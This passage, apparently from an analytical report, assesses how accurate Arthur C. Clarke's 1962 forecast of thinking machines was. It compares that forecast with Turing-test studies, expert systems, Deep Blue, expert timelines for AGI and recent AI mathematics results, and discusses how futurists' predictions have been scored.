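Clarke more probably meant a machine that thinks to some degree about more than one narrow task. It is hard to say exactly when the first one appeared, but a reasonable date is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The program could discuss most subjects and write essays and computer code, though it made many mistakes.

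The Turing test is more demanding. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the three-party version, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 284 psychology undergraduates and online workers and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent. Both models were instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without those instructions, they won only 36 and 38 per cent of their games, respectively.

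The study also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Its best-known script, Doctor, is almost certainly the psychiatric program that Clarke discussed in 1968. ELIZA won 23 per cent of its games, so the interrogators were not simply guessing.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games played in Finland, where the language and culture were expected to help judges catch the machine. The judges gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones, and left three games undecided. The sample is small, but it suggests that the result does not depend on conversing in English with Americans.

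These tests are still easier than the long, wide-ranging one that Clarke described in 1968. The median game in the American study had eight messages, and interrogators mostly made small talk, testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the judges in such tests don't know the people they talk to, and that experienced judges are better at detecting machines.

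The hardest standard is a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, expected within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which almost nobody alive then could have done. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). This is presumably easier to reach than what Hassabis has in mind. Both men have spent their careers trying to build such machines, so they may be too optimistic about the date, but neither thought one already existed.

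| Standard | Year | Distance from 1990 | Distance from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial expert system (XCON) | 1980 | 10 years early | 20 years early |
| Victory over the world chess champion (Deep Blue) | 1997 | 7 years late | 3 years early |
| Conversation on most subjects (ChatGPT) | 2022 | 32 years late | 22 years late |
| Five-minute, three-party Turing test (Jones and Bergen) | 2025 | 35 years late | 25 years late |
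| Full range of human abilities | Not by December 2026; 2028 or 2029 if Hassabis is right | 38 or 39 years late | 28 or 29 years late |

### The case that he missed by decades

Nobody seems to have published this verdict on the AI entry, so the argument for it here is this report's own. Clarke himself comes closest to it in his 1999 postscript about HAL.

His other statements support the case. As late as 1978, he denied that artificial intelligence existed at any level. Computers were much faster by 1990, but they still lacked general intelligence. An expert system covered one subject and usually could not detect when a question fell outside it. In 1991, the organisers of the first Loebner Prize, a public Turing test, limited each conversation to a single topic because no program could handle an open one. It is hard to believe that Clarke would have accepted any of these programs as the artificial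 intelligence he had forecast.

The weakness of this case is that it uses what Clarke said in 1964, 1968 and 1978 to interpret two words he printed in 1962. He might have become more demanding after 1962. But the forecast fails even if he only expected a machine that could talk sensibly, if sometimes wrongly, about most things.

Published reviews of the book are harsher about its other forecasts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on Goodreads in July 2016 that Clarke "did poorly overall" because he was swept up in the excitement of the 1950s, expecting too much of rockets and physics and too little of digital technology. Karpathy still gave the book five stars and praised "The Obsolescence of Man" for predicting the rise of AI, though he noted that Clarke gives few details. Karpathy was giving his general impression as a reader, and did not score individual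 predictions or discuss the date of the AI entry.

Karpathy's diagnosis fits the 2080 entry much better than the AI entry. If Clarke had simply underrated computers, he would have predicted AI too late. Karpathy also lists AI, along with the iPhone and Uber, among the things the world got instead of a lunar base, so he seems to have thought AI had in some sense arrived by 2016, 26 years after 1990.

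Tim Radford's 2011 review in the Guardian does not mention the entries on thinking machines, so he cannot be counted on any side.

### The case that he was roughly right

Some commentators have praised Clarke's predictions in general. Fortune (2024) reviewed his 1964 BBC talk, which included the forecast that machines would start to think, and concluded that he "came pretty close" to guessing the future. tinerj wrote that most of the predictions in the chart had come true, some early. Neither explains what would count as artificial intelligence, so the argument below is again this report's own.

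The best starting point is Samuel's 1962 definition of artificial intelligence as machine methods for problems that seem to require human intelligence. By that definition, artificial intelligence was an industry by 1990. Expert systems did work that companies had paid skilled staff to do, and they went well beyond Samuel's checkers program because businesses relied on them. A careful reader of the chart in 1962 could not have taken that for granted. By Samuel's definition, Clarke put the entry about a decade too late, or two decades if it belongs at 2000, which is respectable for a forecast made so far ahead.

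Clarke probably would not have counted expert systems as artificial intelligence. By 1978 researchers at Stanford had built MYCIN, an experimental expert system that diagnosed blood infections and recommended antibiotics. Doctors did not use it routinely, but it showed what expert systems could do. That year Clarke said that artificial intelligence did not exist yet. He may not have heard of MYCIN, but if he had, he would presumably have called it another moron, since it could discuss nothing except infections.

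The case for Deep Blue is no better, though its date is close to the one Clarke forecast. Clarke had expected die-hards to dismiss a computer chess champion, but their objection was reasonable because Deep Blue could only play chess.

### Can anyone grade it?

Clarke disowned dates in his introduction, and River Neil, another Goodreads reviewer, wrote in 2024 that faulting the book for its timelines "feels empty". A better reason to ignore the dates altogether is that the AI entry is two words long and the standards in the table range from ten years before 1990 to almost forty years after it, so the choice of standard largely determines the verdict.

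Attempts to score Clarke systematically have run into the same problem. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes a study he commissioned from Arb Research in 2022. Arb collected books, essays and interviews by Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, about a third of their non-fiction, and extracted the predictions. Scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

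| Clarke's predictions for 30 or more years ahead | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| About technology only | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% |
| Difficult ones | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% |
| Difficult, about technology, with a definite date | 6 | 5 | 2 | 55% |

Karnofsky thought this was a decent record, but less impressive than Asimov's, because many of Clarke's correct predictions were unexciting and many others were hard to interpret. None of his examples from Clarke concerns thinking machines. Arb covered only a third of the non-fiction, so it may never have scored the chart. We could infer very little about one entry from a success rate of about half.

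The difficulty ratings were also a matter of opinion. Arb used a five-point scale, from things already generally known to prescient predictions with no trend behind them. In 1964, Clarke predicted that satellites would let people do business from anywhere. Arb lowered its rating of this prediction from the difficult group to the middle of the scale, and Karnofsky disagreed.

Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, later asked a language model to grade some of Asimov's predictions from a newspaper article. It gave two points for unambiguously right, one for ambiguous or a near miss and none for unambiguously wrong. Spicer matched ten of the predictions it graded with ones in Arb's list, and the model and Arb gave the same score to seven. Since they disagreed about the other three even though the article states its predictions fairly plainly, graders would probably disagree about the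 AI entry too.

On that scale, the AI entry would probably get one point, which seems fair if only its wording is graded. But the rest of the book rules out two readings of the entry: what computers could already do in 1962, and machines cleverer than people. Most of the other things it could mean came well after 2000. The entry is too vague to show exactly how far off it was, but specific enough that it could be wrong.

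### How the neighbouring entries turned out

Several other entries are right only on a loose reading. The US Air Force began translating Russian documents with a program called Systran in 1970, the chart's date for translating machines, but the output was rough, and fluent machine translation did not arrive until the 2010s. Probes landed on Venus and Mars before 1980, but no person has landed on either. Voyager 1 entered interstellar space in 2012, ahead of the chart's 2020 date for interstellar probes, although it is not headed for any particular star.

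Clarke's forecast for the personal radio was more accurate. Motorola put the first hand-held mobile phone on sale in 1983, between the two dates that readers give for that entry.

The physics entries are easier to judge, because an instrument either detects something or does not. Physicists found evidence of structure inside the proton in 1968, more than thirty years before the date listed for sub-nuclear structure. They first detected gravitational waves in 2015, 25 years after the date on tinerj's list. Fusion power, which the same list puts at 1990, still isn't available commercially. Errors of 25 years or more were therefore common even among entries that are easy to judge, and the AI entry would not stand out.

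A generous reader can still make the chart look very good. tinerj says that the world brain, which Clarke forecast for 2100, is reminiscent of the internet. That would make it one of Clarke's predictions that came true early, but the internet could count only because it is unclear what else a world brain would have to do.

### What other people expected

Clarke's date for artificial intelligence was not unusual for its time. Alan Turing had made a similar forecast in 1950, predicting that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this figure was a separate prediction and not part of the criterion for Turing's test.

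We can check Turing's forecast against the experiment by Jones and Bergen. Interrogators were right 77 per cent of the time against ELIZA, too often to meet the forecast. They were right 64 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 without a persona and 27 per cent with one. In an earlier two-party test by the same researchers, published in 2024, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time. Turing's forecast therefore came true about 24 years late, an error similar to Clarke's.

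Others were bolder. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. That year, Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Clarke was more cautious than Simon about the first thinking machines, and his chart put superior machines about eighty years later than Good did. On Arb's scale of difficulty, the AI entry probably belongs in the middle, with predictions that were speculative but followed the trend.

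The chess programmers whom Wiener quoted in 1960 forecast more accurately than any of these people. A machine called Belle earned the rank of master in the United States in 1983, within the 25 years they had allowed. They knew the problem well, and the chess rating system made their forecast easy to check.

### Does 2080 now look too late?

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge works at the AI company Anthropic and found the proof with its model Claude. The next day, the volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is one of many recent results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of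 the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Machines have long beaten people at particular tasks such as chess. One could count mathematics as another, though it is much broader, and until recently most people would have called proving the Riemann hypothesis a supreme achievement of the human mind. If Clarke had seen such a proof in 1962, he would surely have thought the 2080 entry was close to coming true.

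The forecast hasn't quite come true yet. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Models are also worse than experts at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model matched expert labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people.

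Gaps of this kind can close quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a set of interactive puzzles. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent on the standard version, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

The 2080 entry is therefore probably too late, perhaps by several decades. It would be accurate only if machines that can already prove the Riemann hypothesis stayed behind people in some important respect for another half-century. That could happen if progress stopped on its own or governments stopped it, but Clarke's own 1968 argument about self-improving machines is a reason to expect otherwise.

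If the chart's dates are read as deadlines, an early arrival would fulfil the 2080 entry, but 1990 or 2000 was also a deadline, and Clarke missed it on most of the standards in the table.
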